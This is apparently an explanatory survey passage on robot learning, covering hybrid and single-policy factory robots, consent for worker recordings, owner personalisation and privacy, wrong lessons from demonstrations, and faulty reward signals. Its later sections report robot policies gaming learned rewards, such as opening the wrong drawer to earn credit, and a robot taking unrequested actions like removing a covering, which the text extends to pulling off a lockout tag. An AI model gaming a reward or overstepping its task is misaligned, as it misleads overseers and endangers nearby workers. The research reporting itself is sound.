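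The consequences of failures can matter more than how many there are. An operator at Neuromeka would need less than six minutes to repair seven loose cables. A dropped bracket delays work by a few seconds if the robot detects the drop and picks up another one. But a bracket in the wrong slot may go unnoticed until a worker further down the line reaches for it, and the missing part can then hold up the whole line. A robot that fails often but always signals for help may therefore be more useful than one that fails rarely but reports its failures as successes.

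### Hybrid systems and single policies

Neuromeka's station and FLUX-mimic represent two ways of building a factory robot. In a hybrid system, engineers divide the job into steps, write conventional code for the predictable ones and train networks for the rest. In a single-policy system, one network controls the whole task.

The main argument for the hybrid is reliability. Each motor at Neuromeka requires seven learned steps: one grasp, three insertions and three soldering movements. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, only 93% of motors would be assembled correctly. The station achieved 98.1%, which requires each step to succeed about 99.7% of the time. Engineers can work towards this more easily if they can test each step separately. They can also add a safeguard, such as the half-second rule for insertion, without retraining a network, which could introduce errors elsewhere.

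Kim and colleagues compared their networks with simpler imitation learning and a fine-tuned π0.5, using the same amount of training data. Their networks succeeded more than 99% of the time in 150 trials of each step. The alternatives did worse, especially at insertion. They usually picked up the motor but often turned it the wrong way, which would have made the later steps harder.

This is weaker evidence for hybrid systems than it seems, because an engineer had already divided the task into steps for every method. The researchers tested the alternatives on one step at a time, since teleoperating the robot through the whole job would have required more than five minutes of continuous precision work. The experiment shows that networks with carefully chosen inputs, such as a small image of the area around the hole, learn more from 20 minutes of data than networks that receive the full camera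 image. A single policy with hundreds of hours of industrial training might do much better.

The main argument for a single policy is that it needs less engineering for each new task. Neuromeka's recordings were short, but its system also took more than a year to develop. The team tried and rejected several methods for grasping and insertion, including reinforcement learning on the real station, which repeatedly damaged soldering tips and cables. Some of this work carries over to other jobs. The team rebuilt the soldering process on a different robot by adjusting its stored positions, and used the same design to brush sauce onto pieces of chicken. But an engineer still has to work out a sensible way to divide each task and choose what input each network should get. That is harder for a wire harness that changes shape along its whole length than for a cable tip and a hole.

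Dividing a task also creates points where one part of the system hands over to another. Both of Neuromeka's failures happened at such a point, because the program switched off the insertion network while the cable was still vibrating. A policy that stayed in control might have detected the cable slipping and pushed it back in. It might also have made the same mistake and carried on, as the policies compared with RoboTTT did when they left a screw loose.

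Some systems fall between the hybrid and the single policy. The Mercedes-Benz robot used one model to keep track of the job and another to move its arms and hands, and GR00T 2 can work with a separate planner. These systems still divide the work, but a trained model decides how to divide each job. For a station that will solder the same family of motors for years, a year of engineering can be worthwhile, and the evidence is currently better for the hybrid. A factory with dozens of small tasks that change with every model year has more to gain from a single policy, if it can tolerate or catch the failures.

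### The workers who are filmed

Both designs depend on people showing the robot how to do the work. The BMW project used 76.8 hours of worn-camera video, or about ten eight-hour shifts, while GR00T 2 used 403,000 hours of first-person video, or about 200 years of full-time work.

Chisari and colleagues describe the cameras and tasks in detail, but not the camera wearers' pay or the terms they agreed to. A worker who wears a camera on the job, like those in India whom Hadid and Khandekar reported on, produces both the factory's goods and a recording that can train robots. The normal wage pays for the goods, but whether the worker receives anything for the recording depends on the agreement with the employer or the company collecting the data.

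Workers paid by the hour to record demonstrations may not earn much from them. Neuromeka's station needed about 41 minutes of recordings in total, so even at ten times the normal wage, someone who provided all of them would earn less than a normal day's pay, while the robot could use the skill for years. Paying for each robot that uses the recordings would better reflect their value, but the amount would be hard to calculate once a company has mixed them with thousands of hours from other people.

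Consent is also difficult when the request comes from an employer. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board said employees are unlikely to be able to refuse such requests freely, because they may fear the consequences. Employers in the EU therefore usually need another legal basis for processing their workers' data. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which is taking effect in stages, allows employers to process personal data without consent "for the purposes of employment". It isn't clear whether those purposes include training a robot to do the employee's job.

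Workers who bargain together have more influence. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils, elected bodies that represent employees, a say in the introduction of equipment that can monitor behaviour or performance. A head-mounted camera can monitor both because it records every pause and mistake, so a works council could negotiate who may see the recordings and whether managers may use them to assess anyone. Hyundai's union in South Korea went further in January 2026. After the company presented its plans for the Atlas robot, the union declared that no robot would enter the workplace without an agreement between the union and management.

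## How does a robot adapt to its owner?

The correct way to tidy a kitchen depends on who lives there, whereas engineers can settle on one correct way to assemble a motor. Owners differ over where things belong, how the robot should do each chore, how fast it should move and how close it may come. They also have their own routines and vocabulary. A policy that recognises cups still has to learn which one an owner means by "my cup", the problem addressed in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025). A robot that gives physical help must also adapt to the owner's body. *PARAssist* (2026) describes a dressing system in which users first moved their restricted arm around so that the robot could model their range of movement and comfort.

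An owner could show the robot a preference by including a demonstration in its input. But a recording of one shirt going into a drawer doesn't determine where the next shirt should go, so the robot needs a way to generalise from it.

### General rules from a few examples

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model can turn a few examples from an owner into a rule for a robot that clears objects off the floor. The owner might type that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, and that dark purple and black shirts go in the closet. The language model summarises these examples as "light-coloured clothes in the drawer, dark-coloured clothes in the closet". An image classifier then uses the rule's categories as its labels. The robot drives to the nearest object, finds the label that best fits the camera image, and puts or tosses the object into the matching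 place.

In a written test with 96 sets of preferences, this method chose the right place for 91.2% of new objects. The same model scored 78.5% when it worked directly from the examples without summarising them first, and about 46% when it used only common sense. With summaries written by people, it scored 97.5%, so most of the remaining errors came from the summarising step.

The real robot put away 85.0% of 240 objects. Its overhead camera located 92.5% of them, the classifier recognised 95.5% of those, and the robot successfully handled 96.2% of the recognised objects. Those three rates multiply to 85.0%, so the losses came from locating, recognising and handling objects, not from the personal rules. The team had made the job easier by entering the containers' positions in advance. The owner can also easily check and correct the rule, as with a written list of steps.

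### Rewards from the owner's choices

Some preferences are hard to type. An owner may feel that a robot approaches too fast without knowing what speed would be right. The robot can instead show two movements, A and B, and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each movement has a hidden reward r, and that

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing.

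Suppose the reward falls in proportion to speed, r = −w × speed, and the owner chooses an approach at 0.2 m/s over one at 0.6 m/s in eight of ten comparisons. A probability of 80% requires a reward difference of ln 4, or about 1.39. The speeds differ by 0.4 m/s, so w = 1.39/0.4 ≈ 3.5. For a comparison the owner has never made, between 0.2 and 0.4 m/s, the reward difference is about 0.69, so the model predicts that the owner will choose the slower approach about 67% of the time.

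The calculation fails when there are too few answers. If the owner picks the slower movement all three times, the best-fitting w is infinite, because a larger w always makes those answers more likely. Engineers can assume that extreme values are rare, but with only three answers, that assumption largely determines the result.

The model also assumes that the owner noticed everything. If the slower movement happened to pass closer to the owner's face, the software may infer that the owner likes the robot to come close. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses this by leaving a feature out of the calculation for any question where the person probably didn't pay attention to it.

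Preferences also change with the situation. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), seven people wanted a robot's hand to stay farther from a stove the hotter the stove was. Another wanted the hand at least half a countertop away whenever the stove was on, and one made an exception when the hand was holding a spatula. A single weight for distance from the stove can't represent these differences.

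Comparisons can also exhaust the people who most need a personalised robot. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis about a kitchen robot's speed, distance and notifications. A full set of comparisons required 153 choices. Participants managed about 41 in the 30 minutes allowed, so the full set would have taken almost two hours.

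Participants took just over six minutes to describe their reactions in their own words. A language model turned each description into default settings with exceptions, such as "keep a medium distance, but a large one when approaching the user's side". An ordinary questionnaire took just over four minutes, but participants found it more mentally and physically demanding. A questionnaire may be good enough for three settings. Letting owners speak freely becomes more useful when designers can't foresee what an owner will object to.

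### A memory the robot can consult

A household robot also needs to remember individual facts, such as an allergy or which drawer holds the scissors. Developers can store these facts outside the network, and a planner searches them when a request comes in. Like a prompt, this leaves the network's weights unchanged, but the stored facts last from one day to the next.

PHILIA, a system described in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026), keeps lasting facts and preferences in text files and each day's events in dated notes. If the owner once asked for sugar-free drinks, PHILIA can retrieve that note when the owner later asks for afternoon tea. *MEMORA* (2026) builds its memory around one person's kitchen. Its planner looks up the person's routine first, then any preferences that affect the plan, then the objects involved.

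In *M2HRI* (2026), long-term memory significantly improved robots' recall and awareness of users' preferences, but made less difference to how natural the interaction felt. Searching that memory also depends on the quality of the stored descriptions, a weakness that *Physical AI* points out in a system that files video captions by time and place. If a caption calls a measuring cup a mug, the robot may not find the cup again.

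### An add-on network for each owner

Manufacturers can also put preferences into weights without retraining the whole policy. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) examines for language models. It leaves a large weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, scaled by a number s:

W_owner = W + sBA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, A and B together contain 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. A manufacturer could store one add-on per owner and remove it to restore the original policy. But while the add-on is active, the robot runs on weights that the original safety tests didn't cover.

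*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested in simulation how well robot policies follow preferences. A preference can concern the robot's movement (such as avoiding an object), its technique (such as grasping a mug by its handle) or its choice of object (such as using a coaster to protect the table). Each run gets a preference score of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and a failed task always gets 0.

Before any preference training, π0.5 completed every task that asked for a particular technique, but it mostly did not use that technique. Its average preference score on these tasks was 25%. The table shows the effect of add-on training, in percent.

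| Version of π0.5 | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks with a preference completed | Preference score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No preference training | 97.6 | 66.7 | 37.9 |
| Add-on trained on preferences only | not reported | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| The same add-on in new room layouts | not reported | 37.5 | 28.4 |
| Trained on ordinary tasks, then on preferences | 52.3 | 74.8 | 74.7 |
| Trained on both together | 91.0 | 84.6 | 84.5 |

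The robot could learn preferences, but it often failed after the furniture was moved. Training it on preferences last also made it lose many ordinary skills, an example of catastrophic forgetting. Mixing ordinary tasks into the training prevented most of this loss. Each add-on covered many preferences, and the instruction stated which preference applied, so the experiment doesn't test whether a robot can work out one owner's wishes from experience.

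Even a tiny add-on can make a robot worse at other tasks. Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, trained 256 numbers to make a simulated robot carry objects higher. On the two training tasks, the robot lifted a bowl 120 to 135 mm higher and still succeeded 92% of the time. On eight other tasks, its success rate fell from 96% to 24%.

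Reducing the add-on's strength recovers much of the lost success on other tasks. A second version, trained with a different method, raised the carrying height by 65 mm, but success on the other tasks was only 54%. At 60% strength, it still raised the height by 32 mm, and success returned to 93%. An owner could adjust the strength with a slider, but someone would have to test the robot on chores unrelated to the preference to know how high the slider should go.

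Thoroughly testing a separate add-on for each owner would also be impractical for a company with a million customers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) proposes grouping similar users and training a small number of policies for them. A shared policy matches each owner's preferences less closely, but the manufacturer has far fewer versions to test.

### What home robots learn from owners today

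The best-known home robot on sale is NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X that costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that the first robots would reach American homes at the end of 2026. Contrary Research's *1X* describes initial consumer deployments as under way.

Remote workers do much of the work an owner pays for. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said human operators will do the more complex chores at launch. The owner schedules a session in "Expert Mode", and a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset steers the robot. The company hasn't specified which functions will work without human help at launch, according to OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*.

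1X wants to train its model on recordings from customers' homes. This fleet learning can make every NEO better at folding laundry without teaching any of them how its owner likes towels folded. It is unclear how much an individual NEO will learn about its own household.

Figure, a Californian company, has published better evidence of what its robot can do alone. In September 2026 it tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that the robot had never entered. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without a safety intervention. A model without the earlier training on human behaviour succeeded 9% of the time.

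But this tested how well the robot coped with unfamiliar homes, not how well it adapted to owners. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains that Figure had rented the houses and used one fixed version of the model for each task. The company also decided what counted as a well-made bed.

Assistive robots are a clearer example of learning from the person they serve. With the feeding robot FEAST, the user says or types a preference, and a language model converts it into changes to the robot's step-by-step program. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) reports that two people used it at home for five days, which is a very small trial.

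### Who can see inside the home

During an Expert Mode session, the operator sees through NEO's cameras and hears through its microphones, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* says that owners can bar the robot from parts of the home and that the software may blur people. The technology company remio says in *Inside the 1X NEO Robot* that an operator can't take control without the owner's approval. Even if these protections work as promised, an operator could still see a bank statement or a box of medicine on the table.

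Recordings also raise privacy concerns, because people can view them long after a session ends. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a statement that the company doesn't sell the data or use it to build a profile of the owner, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. Børnich has described privacy as a sliding scale, with the robot working better as an owner shares more data. An owner who struggles with housework may feel pressure to share more than they would like.

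Guests can't choose a point on that scale. Two Chicago residents have sued the makers of delivery robots, alleging that the machines scanned customers' faces and hands without consent. Neely (2026) notes in *Delivery robots need consent and trust, not only cameras (Mashable)* that both companies deny it and that no court has tested the claims. A visitor to a home with a robot could raise the same complaint, and may not know that a remote operator is watching.

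A robot's memory can make people uneasy even if nobody else sees it. *Not Forgotten* (2026) discusses how the robot keeps a complete record while the person forgets, so its recall can feel like surveillance.

When someone sells a robot, its memory may still contain a map of the previous home, family members' faces and the hours when the house was empty. The robot could also keep old habits, such as entering bedrooms without stopping because the last household didn't object. A reset can delete text files and a personal add-on if the manufacturer has kept them separate. It can't remove what a shared policy has already learned from one household's recordings, and any copies on the company's servers must be deleted too. The choice of mechanism therefore affects privacy well before a sale.

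### Households with more than one person

The person who sets up the robot often shares it with others, and one partner may want it to move quickly while the other wants it to move slowly. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) proposes generating arguments from the robot's observations and the users' history, weighing them, and passing the winning preference to the robot as a setting. *COMMET* (2025) covers situations where someone other than the user gives the robot an order or is using the space it needs. A language model uses five earlier cases to predict how the user would want the robot to respond. Five cases are very few, and the other person may want a different response.

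The robot could set its speed and distance to suit the most cautious person present, and use a cautious default for anyone it doesn't know. This would protect a toddler or a visiting grandparent without either having to give an instruction. But the robot would have to detect everyone nearby and recognise the people it knows, which again raises the question of collecting guests' data.

Some choices have no cautious compromise. Suppose a couple without children shows the robot three examples of bottles going under the sink. The robot infers that bottles belong there, and months later it puts drain cleaner within reach of a visiting child. The rule fitted every example, but none of the examples involved children.

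Current policies also handle contradictory requests badly. When Li and colleagues gave a policy a task and an incompatible preference, it completed the task in 33.3% of runs, followed the preference in 29.2% and did neither in 37.5%. A robot in a home would do better to stop and ask, but the benchmark didn't test that.

### Limits that preferences cannot override

An owner in a hurry may want the robot to carry hot tea faster than is safe. If safety is only one term in the reward, a strong enough preference for speed will outweigh it. Suppose the risk of spilling subtracts 5 points and the owner's preference for speed adds 6. The fast movement then scores 1 point higher. A fixed speed limit prevents this because the software rules out every speed above the maximum before it compares scores. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) makes a similar point about force, where a wrongly learned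 preference can be a safety problem and not just a nuisance.

Limits that apply only during training offer weak protection. Tcheng and Zhu penalised their robot whenever its success on the two training tasks fell below 90%. Most versions of the robot stayed near or above 90% on those tasks, but success collapsed on the other eight, which the penalty didn't cover.

Written instructions aren't dependable either. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) gave ten vision-language models household dilemmas and told them which value to put first, such as privacy or efficiency. When the instruction went against a model's usual choice, the models complied only 13% to 25% of the time, and random guessing would have scored about 20%. Without instructions, they tended to favour safety over privacy. But further training on such examples raised one model's compliance from 18% to 78%, and a model trained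 this way might also obey an owner who puts another value ahead of safety.

These were small models that chose between written actions, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest planners. They are still a reason for caution about using "robot constitutions", written rules meant to help a model avoid unsafe actions, as the only safeguard between the model and the motors.

A more robust approach is to limit what personalisation can affect. In PHILIA, stored text can influence how the planner interprets a request, but it can't control the motors directly. Every action must pass through a gateway as a structured request, after the planner has accounted for safety constraints. Shankar and colleagues let the language model choose only among preset values, such as low, medium or high speed, so a misunderstood remark can't produce any other speed.

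The researchers also checked the translation from speech to settings. All 42 preferences that the system inferred were correctly included in its decision rules, and a second language model graded deliberately damaged rules with 97% accuracy. But participants only watched videos in which an operator controlled the robot's arm. The results support the translation, but they don't show that the limits would hold on a robot working beside someone. Choosing those limits for contact force and stopping distance is a separate engineering problem.

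Explicit limits are useful because engineers can change them without retraining the robot, but this is a weakness if the owner can change them too. The manufacturer therefore has to lock the outer range and let the owner adjust the robot only within it.

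## What wrong lessons can a robot draw from watching people?

A demonstration shows a robot what a person did but not why, so the robot can stay within every speed and force limit and still do the wrong thing. It may learn the wrong goal, add actions nobody asked for, react to the wrong cue or copy a dangerous habit. If it then practises on its own, it can learn further mistakes from a faulty measure of success.

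### One video, many goals

Skild AI describes three cases in which S1 departed from its demonstration. In one, the person watered a plant with a watering can, but the robot had only a cup of water and used that. In another, the person filled a glass with juice, but the robot's glass was already nearly full, so the robot only topped it up. In the third, the person dropped an egg too early and made a mess, while the robot did the same step with a controlled movement. The company concludes that S1 treats a demonstration as a description of the goal, not as a path to reproduce.

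A robot can ignore how a person moves when only the result matters, but sometimes the movement matters too. A mechanic can get wheel nuts tight in any order, but uses a star pattern so that the wheel sits evenly. A worker who holds two parts together for ten seconds while the glue sets may look like they are hesitating, but the joint won't hold if the robot skips the pause.

Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, tested whether a simulated robot copies how the demonstrator did a task or only the result. The demonstrations showed two objects being put away in an order that the written instruction didn't mention. A policy trained only to predict the right movements followed that order 52.2% of the time, which is about chance. The researchers then also trained the network to predict the next key moment of the robot's run from the demonstration, and penalised it if it could do so just as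 well from a demonstration in the opposite order. This raised the figure to 84.1%.

Explicit instructions also help. When the instruction stated one order and the demonstrations showed the other, the improved policy carried out the instructed order in 78.8% of runs. A worker could therefore say "hold for ten seconds" while recording the video, although the robot would sometimes ignore this.

Preferences can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a robot carrying coffee across a table loses 1 point per centimetre travelled and w points for passing close to a laptop. The demonstrator took the shortest path, which was 60 cm long and happened to stay clear of the laptop. That path is the best one whether w is 0 or 1,000, so the robot can't learn w from it. If someone later moves the laptop next to that path, and the shortest path that avoids the laptop is now 75 cm long, the robot should take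 the longer path only if w is above 15.

The robot can ask about such gaps. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) estimates which features the person may have overlooked, names them in plain language and requests another demonstration. Real users gave more informative demonstrations after these explanations than after no guidance or after only watching the robot. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines a demonstration with a verbal instruction. "Stay away" could mean away from the laptop, the table or a person, but a demonstrated path that bends around the laptop makes the meaning clear. However, a robot can only ask about features its software tracks, and these may not include glue that is still setting.

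### Actions nobody asked for

Generalist AI trained GEN-1.5 to put a block into a bowl, using one round of weight adjustment on five minutes of demonstrations. When paper covered the bowl, which none of the task recordings showed, the robot could remove the paper, put the block in and sometimes put the paper back. Other versions, trained only to place one block in one bowl, sometimes sorted several blocks by colour or category. When a Lego brick got stuck on the robot's fingertips, the robot pulled it off with its other hand.

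Removing the stuck brick was useful, but the same tendency could be dangerous near live machinery. A robot that has learned to put parts into a press might treat a closed guard the way it treated the paper. It might pull off a lockout tag, which a technician hangs on a switched-off machine to warn others not to start it. Putting the guard back afterwards could make this worse, because a supervisor would see nothing unusual. Even sorting can be dangerous if a worker reaches into the area because the robot appears to have finished.

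Rare improvisations are also hard to find in testing. If a robot improvises once every 1,000 cycles on average, a 100-cycle test has about a 90% chance of missing the behavior. But at 1,440 cycles per shift, the robot would improvise more than once per shift on average.

Generalist AI saw more improvisation when it used fewer rounds of fine-tuning. Longer training on the task might reduce unwanted actions, but it might also reduce useful ones, such as removing the stuck brick. Engineers could add demonstrations in which a person reaches a closed guard and stops. Generalist AI hasn't reported testing such demonstrations or published how often GEN-1.5 improvises. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that imitation learning doesn't itself enforce safety when the robot runs, so the added demonstrations wouldn't guarantee that the robot stops.

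### False causes

A policy can predict a person's actions accurately from something that didn't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian steps into the road.

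Ordinary tests can miss this mistake. Suppose the driver brakes from frame 101 to frame 150 of a 1,000-frame recording, and the light lags the pedal by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in frames 101 and 151, so it is 99.8% accurate. But when the network drives, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes and the light never comes on.

More information can therefore make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment that compared two networks, one of which also received the car's recent path. That network predicted the recorded driving better but had about twice as many collisions on average (6.5 against 3.4).

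Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find the subset that contains the real causes. The system can try different subsets, or ask an expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. This worked in simple control tasks and video games, but the number of subsets doubles with each added input. The robot policy in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) encodes each image as 153,600 numbers, far too many to check every subset. The search for causes is instead part of that policy's training, and the policy outperformed the study's baseline.

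Modern robot policies make similar mistakes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the vision-language-action model π0 on a real arm, recording one task from one camera position and a second task from another. When they requested the second task with the camera in the first task's position, the robot did the first task. It had linked the task to the viewpoint and ignored the instruction.

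Success on these swapped combinations was 20%, and rose to 75% after the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both positions. In simulation, however, success on swapped combinations fell to zero when the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. Engineers therefore need to vary the camera and the task independently.

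Another false cue is the place where an object stood during training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the positions of the requested object and another one in simulation. Five of six VLAs almost always closed the gripper at the old location. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs, although measurements inside the network showed it had usually located the object correctly.

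In the experiments, the instruction influenced π0.5's movements in two ways. It helped the network find the named object in the image, and it triggered a learned movement towards the object's old location. Under a stricter count, the robot reached the moved object in 29 runs. Blocking the first influence reduced this to 0, while blocking the second raised it to 64. With the second influence blocked, the robot still reached objects in their usual places in 199 of 200 runs. Tests with familiar layouts can't reveal the problem because both influences direct the robot to the same place.

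Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the first influence and removed the second, without retraining the policy. Success with moved objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, but the robot still failed more than half the time.

Removing misleading demonstrations can help if engineers can identify them. In *CUPID* (2025), a real robot pulled books from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Horizontal pulls were more common against a white background in the training data, so the policy learned to rely on the colour. The researchers estimated how much each demonstration contributed to failures and removed the worst ones. The robot then succeeded 84% of the time.

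A robot can also learn false causes from people's corrections. Suppose a policy proposes a 2 cm movement and an operator moves the robot 3 cm, so a small correction network should learn to add 1 cm. If the network also receives the policy's proposed movement, it can learn to predict the operator's full 3 cm and subtract the 2 cm. The two outputs then add up to the small network's own prediction of the operator's movement, and the large policy's skill is wasted. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, avoid this by hiding the proposed movement from the correction network. With two hours of human data, their method raised π0.5's success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%. They also note that each known form of causal confusion has needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another.

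### Causes the camera doesn't record

Sometimes the real cause of a person's action is missing from the recording. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes such a cause as a hidden confounder. In the driving example, it could be a hazard that the driver notices but the camera doesn't show.

In a factory, the hidden cause may be a sound or a force. Suppose a worker tests 1,000 gearboxes and rejects the 50 that make a grinding noise, but all 1,000 look the same on video. However much video it learns from, a policy that copies the worker's rejection rate can only reject 5% at random. It would catch two or three of the faulty gearboxes and miss the other 47 or 48, yet it would agree with the worker about 90% of the time. A policy that accepts every gearbox would agree 95% of the time and catch no faults.

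The worker could explain the decision by saying "this one grinds" during the recording. That would tell the engineers what information is missing, but the robot would still need a microphone to hear the grinding. Neuromeka's engineers similarly added a force sensor under the motor to detect stuck cables. Engineers could also show the silent video to another experienced worker and ask what will happen next. If that worker can't tell, the policy probably can't either.

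### Copied habits

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator works dangerously. In *Behavior Uncloning*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this with a robot that hands a knife to a person. They trained the π0.5 policy on 40 demonstrations of passing the knife handle first and 40 of passing it blade first, and the policy learned to do both.

A policy may also copy how often people do something. In two simulated tasks where the demonstrations contained two routes, the policy's choices split 54 to 46 and 56 to 44. If three in ten recorded workers reach past an open guard, a robot trained on those recordings might do the same in roughly three in ten runs.

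Removing the unwanted demonstrations and retraining raised the average rate of completing the task in the desired way from 40% to 88% across four simulated tasks. Wang and colleagues also tried editing the trained policy instead, using a temporary network to recognise the unwanted method and adjusting the policy's weights for fewer than 500 training steps. This raised the average to 84%.

On the real robot, the edited policy completed the handover in 15 of 20 trials, but in three of those it still presented the blade first. When the researchers edited the policy in the opposite direction, it handed over the knife blade-first in 16 of 20 trials. The method makes whichever behaviour the engineers choose more common, so its safety depends on their labels. The researchers say it isn't a certified safety layer.

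A skipped guard would be harder to filter out than a blade pointing forward, because the software has to detect a missing step. Task success is a poor guide to safety. In *DiscoDemo* (2026), simulated robots generated demonstrations through trial and error, and software checked the successful runs for forbidden contact and for knocking a container out of place. Only 31% of successful runs on one task and 24% on another passed. Penalising unsafe behaviour during training raised these figures to 50% and 46%, so about half of the successful runs still failed the checks. Filtering reduced unsafe behaviour more than the penalty did.

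The right filter also depends on the setting. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) gives the example of spilling liquid, which is a serious hazard in an older person's home but may matter less in a factory. A movement that is safe for a person may also be unsafe for a robot. In *Imitating What Works* (2026), a robot copying how a person in a video moved an object could hit the table with its wrist if it had grasped the object from the wrong direction. The researchers simulated each combination of grasp and movement and discarded the ones that failed.

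Someone could also tamper with the training data or instructions, so Liang and colleagues recommend controlling who can add demonstrations and keeping independent safety limits.

### Faulty success signals

A robot that practises a task needs a signal of whether it has succeeded. If the signal is wrong, the robot can learn to trigger it without doing the task. In a nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model gave the robot increasing reward during training, but the robot never completed the assembly. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that general-purpose models such as GPT-5, which is no longer current, mainly failed in this way. The models often missed brief events, misjudged partly hidden objects and gave credit for being close to the goal.

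Such failures are easier to miss when real success also improves. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A network called Robometer scored each run from camera images and the instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures from opening the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points.

The researchers then tested the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials per row. The table gives the results in percent.

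| Source of the reward during practice | Opened the middle drawer | Failed by opening the upper drawer |
|---|---:|---:|
| No practice | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| The simulator's record of the correct drawer | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer with corrected images | 18.3 | 10.8 |

A developer who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that practice with Robometer had worked. In simulation, when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer gave a random success a higher score than a random failure only 54% of the time. The figure across all failures was 85%, which made Robometer seem accurate, but most of those failures involved little movement and were easy to recognise.

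Practice can make both successes and wrong-drawer failures more common because it favors actions that score better than the alternatives. Suppose the policy opens the right drawer in 17% of runs, opens the wrong one in 14%, and achieves little in the remaining 69%. If opening either drawer scores 0.6 and achieving little scores 0.1, the exponential formula used in reinforcement learning, with λ = 0.5, raises the right-drawer rate to about 30% and the wrong-drawer rate to about 25%, while the share of runs that achieve little falls to about 45%.

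Developers can therefore look for this problem before training by running the initial policy, sorting its failures by type, and checking whether any type scores higher than the runs it could replace. In a stacking task, Luo and colleagues used this method to predict which of three object arrangements would cause the problem. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement but didn't increase it in the other two.

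Their fix changes the images before Robometer scores them. Software redraws the scene with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original position. If the robot has wrongly opened the upper drawer, the corrected images show it closed, so the robot gets no credit for moving it. This almost eliminated the increase in wrong-drawer failures. However, the training took place in a simulator, where the position of every object is already available. In a factory, a camera system would have to determine those positions.

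*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) explains that many methods for learning rewards from human video judge a frame by how soon the video ends. If a person stops for 30 seconds to answer the phone, every earlier frame appears 30 seconds further from the goal. The videos also show mostly successful work, so a network trained on them may reward a failed attempt that looks like a successful one.

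Their method predicts how points on the relevant object should move next and rewards the robot when the real movement goes in the same direction. A pause then affects only the reward at that moment, and waving the gripper near a microwave door earns no reward unless the door moves. The researchers report that, starting from ten demonstrations on the robot, an hour of practice could raise its success rate on a task by more than 30%.

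A reward also shouldn't depend on a signal that the robot can trigger by accident. Neuromeka's insertion network gave a success signal while a cable was still vibrating, so a robot that practised with that signal might learn to shake the cable. An electrical test of the finished motor would be less likely to give a false success, but the result would arrive later and wouldn't show which movement caused a fault.

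## Does a robot stay reliable when its policy keeps changing?

Engineers can often retrain a robot's policy to correct something it learned wrongly, but retraining may damage skills that already worked. Even if it doesn't, the engineers ran their earlier tests on the old weights, so they have to work out how far the results still apply.

### How researchers measure forgetting

Fine-tuning a policy on a new task can cause catastrophic forgetting. For example, π0.5 lost many of its ordinary skills after preference training. The loss function measures only the error on the new data, so training can make the policy worse at older tasks.

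To measure forgetting, researchers train a policy on several tasks in sequence. They test each task right after the policy has learned it, then again after each later task:

forgetting of task k = average of (c_k,k − c_m,k) over all later tasks m

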